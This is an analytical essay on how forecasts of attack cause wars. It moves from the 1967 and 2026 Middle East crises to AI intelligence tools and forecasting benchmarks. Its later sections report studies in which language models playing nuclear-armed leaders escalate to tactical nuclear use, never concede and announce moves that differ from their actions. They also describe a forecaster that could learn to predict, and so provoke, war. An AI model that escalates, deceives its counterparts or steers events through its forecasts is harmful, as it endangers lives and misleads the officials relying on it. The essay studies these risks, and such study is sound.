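Palestinian groups based in Syria had been crossing into Israel to carry out sabotage, and Israeli leaders had threatened to retaliate. In April Israeli pilots shot down six Syrian fighter jets. Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November, but had made clear that it applied only to a full-scale Israeli attack, not a raid.

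On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to invade Syria. Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, found from Egyptian sources that the warning of about 11 brigades came through at least three channels. Soviet officials gave it to Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, as he passed through Moscow, and to Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry in Cairo. Repeating the same report through several channels made it look better supported than it was.

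President Gamal Abdel Nasser mobilized on 14 May and sent troops into the Sinai desert, towards Israel. He also sent his chief of staff, General Muhammad Fawzi, to Syria to check the report. Fawzi found no sign of the brigades, and Syrian aerial photographs showed nothing unusual on the Israeli side, but the Egyptian troops kept moving. Over the next few days Egypt told the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeepers along the border. On the night of 22 May it closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea, to Israeli ships.

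Nasser knew that Israel would regard the closure as grounds for war. In *The June War*, Parker (1992), an American diplomat who was serving in Cairo at the time, reports that sources differ on the chance of war Nasser gave, with figures from 50 to 100 percent. Parker remarks that Nasser judged the likelihood of war well but was wrong about who would win. Egyptian army planners had reported in December that the army could not confront Israel while a third of its forces were fighting in Yemen. The report went to Nasser's deputy, Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, who apparently did nothing with it.

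The Soviet report therefore explains Egypt's first step much better than its later ones. By the time Nasser closed the strait, he had known for a week that the evidence for an Israeli attack was poor. Parker thinks Nasser felt he had to act as the leader of Arab nationalism and believed his army was ready.

Egyptian minutes of talks in Moscow from 25 to 28 May make it unlikely that the Soviet Union invented the report to start a war, though some writers suspect it did. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told the Egyptian defence minister that Egypt had already won politically and militarily, and asked, "What do you want now?" A Soviet diplomat privately begged an Egyptian colleague not to start a war, because the Soviet Union was no match for the United States. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* describes a book whose contributors also conclude that Moscow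 did not intend a war. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argue in *Foxbats over Dimona* that it did.

Israel had meanwhile called up its own reservists, who made up most of its army and much of its workforce, so it could not wait long. On 26 May its foreign minister, Abba Eban, told Washington that Israel had information about an imminent Egyptian attack. American analysts disagreed. According to the historian Michael Oren, Amer had in fact planned an attack for the next day, but Nasser cancelled it. On 30 May Jordan joined Egypt in a defence pact. The Israeli cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and the next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, beginning a war that lasted six days.

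Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet during the Six-Day War of 1967, said in a 1982 speech that the Egyptian troops in Sinai "do not prove that Nasser was really about to attack us" and that Israel had decided to attack him. If Begin was right, the war was less purely preemptive than it is in textbook accounts. Israel's leaders feared an Egyptian attack, but they also wanted to reopen the Strait of Tiran and thought their position would worsen if they did nothing.

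Karsh (2017) denies that the false report mattered much. He argues that the Arab states' total rejection of a Jewish state made another general war "a foregone conclusion". Some later war may have been inevitable, but that doesn't explain why war came in June 1967. Nasser had no apparent plan to move his army into Sinai that spring until he heard that Syria was in danger, and without the army there he could hardly have closed the strait. So the false expectation very probably affected when the war happened, and perhaps whether it happened at all.

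### The attack on Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli strike in Tehran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, gave reporters an unusually explicit account of a preemptive decision.

Rubio said Washington knew that Israel was going to strike Iran and that Iran would respond by attacking American forces. He said Washington expected "much higher casualties" if it waited (AFP, *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran*, 2026). He also said that Iran had delegated the orders to its field commanders and placed its missiles in advance, and that it would have retaliated automatically (ABC News, *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack*, 2026).

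Iran retaliated almost at once, which Rubio took as proof that he had been right. The retaliation confirmed his forecast that Iran would shoot back if attacked, but it doesn't show whether Iran would have attacked if left alone. Administration officials had made the stronger claim that it would have to reporters on the day of the attack, and no intelligence supported that claim, according to Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split*.

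Rubio's reasoning also took Israel's attack as given. Suppose Norland's ally is about to attack Surland, and Surland will certainly shell Norland's bases in return. Norland expects to lose 4 if it joins the attack and 10 if it waits to be shelled, so joining looks better. But if the ally does not attack, the chance that Surland will shell the bases is only 5 percent, and Norland's expected loss is 0.5. Joining is therefore the best choice only if Norland can't restrain its ally or does not want to. Israeli officials told Axios that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu would not have attacked without President Trump's approval and would have postponed the strike if Trump had wanted to keep negotiating.

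Rubio said that the expected Israeli strike explained only the timing, and that the operation "needed to happen" in any case. On 3 March he told reporters that Trump had "determined we were not going to get hit first", according to Scripps News. He added that Iran wanted to build enough missiles and drones that nobody could touch its nuclear programme. This is a preventive motive, and by Rubio's account it would have been enough without the fear of an imminent attack. If so, the war would fail Reiter's test.

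Michigan Public's *What the Trump administration says about why it went to war* (2026) collected other officials' reasons. Trump mentioned Iran's killing of protesters and its support for armed groups abroad, and complained that Iran had twice backed out of a nuclear deal. He said Iran would soon have had missiles that could reach the United States, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had reported the previous spring that Iran could not build one before 2035. He denied that Israel had drawn him into the war and said he had forced Israel's hand. His press secretary said he had "a good feeling" that Iran was going to strike American forces. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating the talks, said they had been making progress.

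Of these events, Iran's precautions best fit the spiral model. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025, so its leaders had good reason to expect another attack. If Rubio described their orders correctly, they had arranged for their missiles to be fired even if the leadership was dead. This was a sensible precaution against a surprise attack and might have deterred one, but it also gave Washington a reason to hit the missiles first.

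### Arms races and satellites

Governments that expect a war usually arm long before anyone strikes, so some scholars have studied the effect of arms races instead. The political scientist Michael Wallace published the most striking result in 1979, after checking whether the two sides in 99 serious great-power disputes from 1816 to 1965 had been in an arms race beforehand. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different rules.

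| | Disputes that followed an arms race | Of these, ended in war | Other disputes | Of these, ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Wallace had counted each pair of opponents in the two world wars separately, so a single war could appear in his figures many times. Diehl combined these pairs. He also required both sides to have armed quickly, because a dispute could count as an arms race on Wallace's index when only one side had. With these changes, the difference in how often disputes with and without arms races ended in war nearly vanished. Three of Diehl's 12 arms races ended in war, compared with the one or two expected at the rate of his other disputes.

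Susan Sample reworked the data in the 1990s and again found a link between arms build-ups and war, though a weaker one than Wallace's. Some disputes that followed a build-up ended quietly but led to war within five years, so a study of each dispute's immediate outcome would miss those wars. Among major powers the link held before 1945 but not afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons made those powers more careful.

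All three had started from disputes, so they missed any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison corrected for this in 2005 by starting from a list of long-running rivalries. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into a dispute and more likely to go to war, which counts against the idea that arming usually deters. But rivals may race to arm because they already expect war for other reasons.

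Schelling's argument implies that a government with less to fear from surprise has less reason to strike first. Reconnaissance satellites offer a test of this, since they make surprise attacks harder. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared countries' satellites with their military disputes between 1950 and 2010. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they conclude that the spread of satellites appears to have contributed to peace.

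The countries that could afford such satellites before 2010 were mostly rich, strong or nuclear-armed, so other governments had reasons to avoid fighting them anyway. Statistical controls can remove some of this difference but probably not all of it. Satellites also do little against an attacker who is willing to attack without surprise. Early and Gartzke pointed out in Good Authority that Russia could not invade a larger part of Ukraine covertly, and in February 2022 it invaded openly.

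### Why the counts cannot isolate a forecast

A count of wars can show how many began because a government expected an attack, but not how often such expectations led to war. Lindley estimates that there have been 23 preemptive and preventive wars. If governments have seriously feared an attack 100 times since 1816, 23% of those fears ended in such a war, but if they have done so 1,000 times, only 2.3% did. Nobody has a full list of these fears, because governments that were afraid but did nothing seldom left records that historians would think to look for. RAND included four cases in which leaders considered striking first and decided against it, but warned that its cases were not a random sample and could not show how often states strike first.

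Even a complete list of expected attacks would mislead readers about whether expecting war causes it, because governments tend to predict wars where wars are likely. Suppose there are 200 crises. Without a warning, 100 of them would each have a 40 percent chance of war, and the other 100 a 4 percent chance. Intelligence services warn of war in 80 of the dangerous crises and 10 of the mild ones, and each warning cuts the chance of war by a quarter. About 24 of the 90 crises with a warning will end in war, or 27 percent, compared with about 12 of the 110 without one, or 11 percent. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that warnings more than double the danger, even though they reduce it.

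The arms-race studies have the same problem. An arms race may cause a war, or a quarrel over territory may cause both. To tell which, a researcher needs something that changes what a government expects without changing how dangerous its neighbour is.

Accidents sometimes cause false warnings of attack that are unrelated to the other side's plans. An exercise tape caused the one that alarmed Brzezinski in 1979, and sunlit clouds caused the one Petrov received in 1983. The best study design would compare crises in which a government received such a false alarm with similar crises in which it did not. Cloud cover might supply more cases, since it hides some troop movements from satellites but not others, although armies also consider the weather when they choose a day to attack.

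War is too rare for this comparison. If a crisis normally has a 10 percent chance of ending in war and a false alarm raises it to 15 percent, a researcher would need about 680 crises of each kind to detect the difference reliably. The standard database lists some 2,300 military disputes since 1816, and very few involved an accidental alarm. Researchers could more practically study whether the alarmed government raised its readiness and whether its rival responded, since both happen far more often than war.

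Researchers can work around the shortage of evidence by running war games in which randomly chosen teams receive a forecast that war is likely. No other design gives the researcher complete control over the forecast. But the players don't face the losses of a real war, and they may be bolder or more careful than a real cabinet.

Among real crises, May 1967 comes closest to the accidental alarm such a study needs, because the Soviet report of Israeli brigades was false and was not prompted by Israeli troop movements. The case is still imperfect because Israeli leaders had been threatening Syria for weeks. Those threats made the report believable to Nasser and might have led to war without it.

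## What AI forecasters and advisers do today

Intelligence agencies now use AI to help write the assessments that governments use to form their expectations of war. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that in 2025 the agency used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency also plans to build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

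Ellis said the coworkers would not do the analysts' thinking. They would flag trends, edit drafts, check them against the agency's standards and help draft key judgments. Key judgments are the conclusions at the front of an assessment, and a busy president may read nothing else. In 1984 Reagan received a key judgment that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. Helping to draft these judgments comes closer to thinking than Ellis allowed, because whoever writes the first draft has some influence over how confident they sound.

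A contributor to the CIA's journal warned in June 2026 that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce many convincing but wrong explanations of the same evidence, and a hurried analyst may accept one uncritically. The models may also draw analysts towards the most common interpretation, although agencies train analysts to look for dissenting ones. The article recommends recording which parts of an assessment came from a machine and comparing several models. The warning is plausible, but the article supports it with argument, not a test of working analysts.

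Public evidence shows that intelligence agencies have begun using AI, but it does not show that AI has changed any government's expectation of war. Defense One's account of the speech mentions no decision that relied on the first AI-generated report.

### Why war is hard to predict by machine

The Special Competitive Studies Project, the Washington organisation that hosted Ellis's speech, wants American agencies to use more AI. But Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) concluded in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, the project's report with Britain's Alan Turing Institute, that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They reviewed three years of research and interviewed British and American officials, academics and companies.

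They give two main reasons. The first is that wars are rare and researchers have recorded their causes inconsistently, so a program has few good examples to learn from. Reiter's list, for instance, contains only 67 wars between states in 165 years. The second is that wars and revolts can depend on the choices of individuals, which even good secret intelligence may not reveal. No database of risk factors would have included the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring.

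Rhombus Power, an American company, reportedly made accurate AI predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A single success is weak evidence that its system is reliable, because a system that often warns of war will sometimes be right. To judge the system, an agency would also need to see the company's warnings of wars that never happened.

Balakrishnan and colleagues think AI is most promising for tracking signs of conflict and for setting out what might follow a sudden shock. They want analysts to treat each model's output as one data point among several. But they also propose eventually building a simulation that runs the known causes of conflict and stability thousands of times. The KGB had a similar aim for its VRYAN model. The new simulation would need a record of how often its warnings were right, which VRYAN lacked.

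### Raven Sentry and the attacks that did not come

The American military used an AI system called Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks on towns in Afghanistan. A small team built it because the military had fewer people to gather intelligence as its troops withdrew from 2019 onwards. Raven Sentry used unclassified data, including weather, news reports, social media and records of past attacks. It had an advantage over any system that predicts wars between states, because insurgents attacked often enough to provide plenty of examples.

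Thomas Spahr, an American colonel who later described the project, said that by October 2020 attacks followed about 70 percent of the system's highest-confidence warnings. He thought human analysts were about as accurate but much slower. The system shut down when the Americans left in August 2021.

By that measure, a warning that leads insurgents to call off an attack counts as a mistake. Suppose Raven Sentry had issued 100 of its strongest warnings, and insurgents had planned to attack 90 of the places it named. If commanders had reinforced 40 of the 100 places, about 36 of those would have been real targets. If the insurgents had then called off half of those 36 attacks, 72 attacks would have taken place, and the system would have scored 72 percent instead of 90. A less accurate system that was right 72 times, and that every commander ignored, would have got the same score.

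Commanders could separately score the warnings they did not act on. But they would probably reinforce the places they thought most in danger, so the remaining warnings would be the weaker ones. A fairer test would be to choose by lot which warnings to answer when there were too few troops to answer them all, though few commanders would agree to that.

### Forecasting the 2026 war with Iran

Researchers can measure accuracy more reliably when nobody acts on the forecasts. ForecastBench puts questions about events that have not yet happened to both AI models and people. In 2024 the models did substantially worse than expert forecasters (Li, Li and Zhou 2026, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*). In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported a smaller gap. After an adjustment for difficulty, the best forecasters had a Brier score of about 0.08 and the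 best model about 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The two scores are roughly equivalent to always giving 72 percent and 68 percent, respectively, to whatever turned out to happen.

Those scores cover many kinds of question, including share prices and the weather, so they are only a rough guide to forecasts of war. Li and colleagues tested five models on a war directly, at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli attack on Iran to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment they gave the models the news published beforehand and asked for probabilities, on 42 questions in all. The models' training ended before the war, so it could not have included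 the outcomes. Li and colleagues then checked the answers against events, allowing at least a week for each question.

Each forecast was scored by how close its probability came to the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on the war's economic effects, at 0.79, and worst on which countries would join the war and what Iran's leaders would do, both at 0.67.

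This score rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.58 by reporting that probability and 0.70 by claiming to be certain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bolder models may have scored higher for this reason, and they treat the scores as a supplement to reading the answers. The scores can be converted back into the probabilities the models gave, which are more informative.

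| Question, and date of the news supplied | Average probability | Range across models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the United States strike Iran? (27 February) | 81% | 75–90% | It did the next day |
| Could it put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action? (27 February) | 52% | 36–65% | It did not |
| Will Iran withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments? (2 March) | 82% | 66–95% | Not by the time of the study |
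| Could nuclear weapons be used in the conflict? (2 March) | 9% | 3–15% | No |

The models were right that an attack on Iran was likely, but the probabilities each gave for the first two possibilities add up to well over 100 percent. GPT-5.4, for example, put the chance of American strikes at 75 percent and the chance that Washington would favour sanctions or diplomacy at 60 percent. Both could happen, since a government can try diplomacy first and attack later, but the answers clearly depended on how the researchers worded the question, as they did in the Cold War polls. An official who asked only the second question would have concluded that war was about as likely as not.

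Later news may also have leaked into the test. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked, based on news up to 28 February, whether Iran would retaliate, it referred to Iranian missile strikes that had already hit American bases and named Iran's new supreme leader, whose succession Li and colleagues date to 3 March. Some news sites may have updated their articles after publishing them. The quoted answers for 27 February seem less affected, since they treat the talks between Washington and Tehran as still under way.

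The models were less successful at forecasting how the war would end. Before the first strikes, they all expected a fairly quick settlement. By 6 March they mostly expected several more weeks of fighting and then an informal ceasefire, with any lasting settlement months or years away.

### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

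The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions or withdrawals, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

The rules explain part of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and the game ended when one side had gained enough, a player surrendered, both launched everything, or time ran out. The game could not end in a settlement, so it left out the bargain at the center of Fearon's question, which was why governments fail to find an agreement that would leave both better off. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to concede, or that they thought any concession would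 ruin their reputations. A version of the game that rewarded both sides for a treaty would help test these explanations.

The forecasts were fairly accurate on average. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and measured how far each forecast was from the rival's actual action.

| Model | Average error, in points | Usual mistake | Within 50 points | Rival's move at least 200 points higher than forecast |
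|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Almost none | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Expected too little aggression | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Expected too much aggression | 51% | 8% |

The numbers are easy to misread because the points are spaced unevenly. Large military exercises count as 40 and a full-scale conventional assault as 80, so a forecast of exercises falls within 50 points of an assault, even though a warning service exists mainly to tell the two apart. The table also does not compare the models with a simple rule, such as assuming that the rival will repeat its last move.

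Accurate forecasts did not make the games more peaceful. Claude forecast best and used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, more than either rival. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when there was no deadline. Its opponents correctly forecast this and took advantage of it, so it lost every such game against another model. After nuclear threats and strikes, the rival became less aggressive only 25 percent of the time. But GPT-5.2 playing against itself avoided nuclear war for 40 turns, as Kydd would expect of two states that want only security.

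The forecasts failed worst when a deadline changed the rival's behaviour. GPT-5.2 won 75 percent of the games that ended on a fixed turn. In one of them, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear test or demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Zeira made a similar mistake in 1973, when he judged Egypt by its past caution.

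One scenario tested the fear of attack directly by telling the models that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failure to act first meant "certain destruction". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one such game. GPT-5.2 chose the last step before it, and a simulated accident turned that into all-out war. In another game, Claude noticed that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and reduced its aggression that turn.

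The briefing left little room for any other choice. Schelling's householder had to estimate how likely the burglar was to shoot, but these players learned at the start that waiting would be fatal. The result shows that a model may act on an alarming report it has been told to believe, but not how it would judge whether the report was true.

### What moves a model towards war

Payne's games were too complicated to show which facts led a model to attack. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler test. He described five possible military interventions and varied seven facts about each, such as the expected casualties and the chance of victory. He gave each of the 640 resulting versions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 100 times. The model answered with a number from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

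The average answer was about 35. Strong public support at home raised it by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by between 6 and 9 points. Telling the model that its window of opportunity was closing, the usual argument for preventive war, added only about one point.

One of the five interventions closely resembles the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Chupilkin calls it preemptive, but the enemy in the story is suspected of rebuilding forbidden weapons and is not about to attack, so the war would be preventive by Levy's distinction. The experiment shows that a forecast of victory can make a model more willing to fight. It did not test a forecast of attack, because none of the seven facts was the chance that the enemy would attack.

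Chupilkin then gave one of the scenarios, modelled on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to four other models. He emphasises that most of them gave the greatest weight to the same facts, but the differences between them look at least as important. GPT-4o, the larger version of the first model, averaged 2 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39. A closing window added 19 points to Claude's score, and a better chance of victory made it less willing to invade, which is hard to explain.

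None of this shows whether people would have chosen differently. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by the wording of the scenario. Lamparth and colleagues also stress that the two groups agreed on much of the general response. The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

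### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Playing a president is a different task from advising one. In Payne's games nobody could overrule the model, ask it to reconsider or telephone the other side. Its nuclear strikes killed no one, and it may have responded as if the crisis were a game to be won. In the Iran study, newer models from the same three companies acted as outside analysts and estimated the chance of nuclear use at 3 to 15 percent. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model's recklessness as a player is a poor guide to its forecasts. Even so, 15 percent is high for something no government has done in war since 1945.

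These experiments did not test how far leaders would follow a model's advice, because no human decision-makers received any. A cabinet might ignore a model that recommended a nuclear strike, but it would be less likely to notice if the model regularly overestimated the chance of an enemy attack by ten percentage points.

The experiments are better evidence that the choice of model and the wording of the question both affect the advice. Ellis said the CIA wanted to buy from several companies so that no single one could limit how the agency used AI. Chupilkin's results suggest another reason to do so, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave very different advice about invading a neighbour. Payne's results suggest testing any AI adviser with and without a deadline, since real crises often have one, such as the 48 hours Austria gave Serbia in 1914.

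Companies have since released newer models than any in Payne's or Chupilkin's experiments, and it is unclear whether these would behave differently. Payne found some continuity between generations. In an earlier study, he and a colleague had models play almost 32,000 rounds of a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with or betray the other. OpenAI's models cooperated even when this badly hurt their results, and Google's exploited cooperative partners, much as their successors did in the nuclear games. But GPT-4o and its smaller version, released by the same company in the same year, differed by 30 points on whether to invade, so a model's family does not reliably predict its advice. Finding out how newer models behave requires running the same games on each one as it appears, as Payne recommends. He says that some of the further work he proposes has begun.

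## How an AI forecaster could start a spiral or stop one

An AI adviser that overestimated the chance of attack would mislead the rival government as well as the cabinet it advised if the rival read the same forecasts or saw how the cabinet acted on them. Computer scientists call a forecast "performative" if it changes what it forecasts (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, *Performative Prediction*, 2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route. So many drivers take it that the road clogs, and the forecast turns out wrong.

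Merton's failing bank was the same kind of case. The newer work adds a way to calculate where a forecast will settle as people react to it and the forecaster reacts to them. Perdomo and colleagues note that developers who ignore this effect see only that their data have changed, and routinely retrain the model on the new data. A forecaster that is repeatedly retrained this way can drift far from its first estimate.

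### Two governments read one forecast

Suppose an AI system publishes a forecast *p*, the chance that a government in the present crisis will strike first. Norland and Surland both read it, and each takes it as the chance that the other will strike. Of all the governments that might be in this position, 2 percent strike whatever the forecast and 10 percent never strike. Each of the other 88 percent strikes if *p* is above its own threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. The threshold in the burglar game, 4 in 7 (about 0.57), is in that range.

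The share of governments that strike, g(p), therefore depends on the forecast:

- g(p) = 0.02 if p is below 0.3
- g(p) = 0.02 + 2.2(p − 0.3) if p is between 0.3 and 0.7
- g(p) = 0.90 if p is above 0.7

In the middle of the range, raising the forecast by one percentage point makes another 2.2 percent of governments strike. The 2.2 is the 88 percent divided by 0.4, the width of the range.

A forecast that is accurate once everyone has reacted to it is a fixed point, where g(p) = p. A forecast of 0.02 is a fixed point because only the determined 2 percent strike. A forecast of 0.90 is another, because everyone strikes except the 10 percent who never do. Between 0.3 and 0.7, a fixed point must satisfy p = 0.02 + 2.2p − 0.66, so 1.2p = 0.64 and p = 0.533.

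The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because the public would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that an accurate forecast can still exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), begins from their results. In the case of war, more governments strike than a forecast of 0 implies, and fewer strike than a forecast of 1 implies. If their response to the forecast has no jumps, some forecast in between must be accurate.

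But some of the three fixed points are easier to reach than others. Suppose the forecaster publishes a probability of 0.50 in many similar crises, then uses the share of governments that struck as its next forecast.

| Round | Starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The governments in the two columns have the same weapons, quarrels and thresholds. If the two governments in each column decide independently, the final chance that at least one of them strikes is about 4 percent in the left column and 99 percent in the right.

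The fixed point at 0.533 is unstable. A forecast one point above it produces a share of strikes 2.2 points above it, and the next forecast is even further away. A forecaster would stay at 0.533 only if it started exactly there.

The same steps could happen within a single crisis, because governments usually prepare before they strike. If the forecaster updates its estimate as governments fuel aircraft and recall reservists, five rounds might take a week or an afternoon.

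### An accurate forecast of a war it caused

Forecasters usually check whether their forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 90 percent chance happen 90 percent of the time. All three fixed points pass this test. An auditor who examined the forecasts of 0.90 would find that 90 of every 100 governments had struck, but could not tell from the record that 88 of those 90 would have stayed at peace under a forecast of 0.02.

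*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts of events it influences, even when people react to the forecasts erratically. The data will then look as if the forecasts had no influence and the forecaster were simply very good.

Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can still be very inaccurate. In one of his examples, an event is always one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast is ever right. A forecaster that switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0 would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time and cut the error to 0.01.

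The expected squared error, which the Brier score averages over forecasts, does differ among the three forecasts in the Norland example. At a fixed point it equals p(1 − p).

| Fixed point | Chance that at least one government strikes | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | 0.020 |
| 0.533 | 78% | 0.249 |
| 0.90 | 99% | 0.090 |

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy does not always favor peace. Peace has the lowest error here only because the invented percentages make it the most predictable outcome. Suppose instead that 10 percent of governments always strike and 2 percent never do. The stable fixed points are then 0.10, with an error of 0.090, and 0.98, with an error of 0.020. A system trained only to reduce its error, and able to learn how its forecasts affect governments, would then score best by forecasting war.

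An AI forecaster's developers could train it on a different measure, one that also penalizes war. Perdomo mentions such measures, which favour a particular outcome. A government would then have to wonder whether a low probability of war was an estimate or an attempt to calm it down. If it suspected the latter, it might stop responding to low probabilities.

### A message from someone who wants a conflict

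So far the forecaster has had no stake in the crisis. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) study what happens when a third party wants conflict and everyone knows it. One of their examples is the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants who, they say, had the backing of Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilized for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face India's.

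In their model, an agitator in Norland wants Norland to be aggressive and Surland to be peaceful. He can only make a public statement, but he knows how willing Norland's leader is to fight, and Surland does not. If the leader is firmly peaceful or firmly aggressive, a provocation would only make Surland more hostile, so the agitator keeps quiet. He speaks up when the leader would stay peaceful if left alone but would turn aggressive if he expected Surland to be aggressive.

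Surland hears the provocation and concludes that Norland's leader is about to turn aggressive. Surland turns aggressive too, unless its government is one that never would. Norland's leader foresees this and does what Surland expected. This can happen even if neither government believes the agitator or shares his aims, as long as each thinks the other will react.

The agitator's silence also does some damage. Surland learns from it that Norland's leader is not one of the waverers, who would have been peaceful if left alone. Surland then has more reason to worry about Norland's leader, and both governments behave more aggressively than they would if there were no agitator. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story.

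Both governments would gain by ignoring the agitator, but neither could trust the other's appeal for calm, because a government planning to attack would make the same appeal. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak to voters. The agitator has influence only where fear makes governments more aggressive. Where fear makes them back down, an agitator has no influence in the model, and only a pacifist can change what happens.

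Like the agitator's statement, a public AI forecast of war can influence people who don't believe it. Norland's ministers may think the system is worthless and still move their aircraft, because Surland's ministers might believe it. If the system usually publishes a warning when it predicts war, a day without a warning suggests that it doesn't predict one.

*Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017) tested a similar situation in a laboratory. An informed third party sent a public message to two players in conflict before they chose how to act. The third parties did not use their messages strategically, although the theory says they should. Hawkish messages still made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely, and the players responded in much the same way whatever the sender's incentives were. The experimenters think the message worked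 as a focal point, Schelling's term for an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. Laboratory volunteers have much less at stake than a cabinet, but the result suggests that knowing a forecaster is biased may not stop readers from being swayed by it.

### Where a machine differs from an analyst

Human analysts can also publish alarming forecasts, so whether an AI system is more dangerous depends partly on how much its readers trust it. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"* that people already tend to accept what computers tell them, and that chatbots strengthen the habit by appearing to reason and reflect. Suppose Norland's analysts put the chance of attack at 0.10 and the AI system puts it at 0.90. A cabinet that gives the system a quarter of the weight arrives at 0.30, which is below every threshold at which a government would act. If it gives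 the system three quarters of the weight, it arrives at 0.70, which is above all of them.

Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, doubts that leaders will follow an AI forecaster so readily. A former head of American counterintelligence policy, he thinks that the more a decision matters, the less people will want to leave it to machines. He also points out that no system can help a leader who has already made up his mind, and cites Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. Brenner bases both claims on how people behave in other settings, not on studies of cabinets.

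Speed is a clearer difference. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua observes that a government needs less confidence to take precautions than to decide what an event means. A faster warning therefore leads it to take precautions sooner but does little to speed up its interpretation of the event. The government then ends up reacting to its rival's reactions. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue that no Cold War proxy conflict became a war between great powers partly because leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other.

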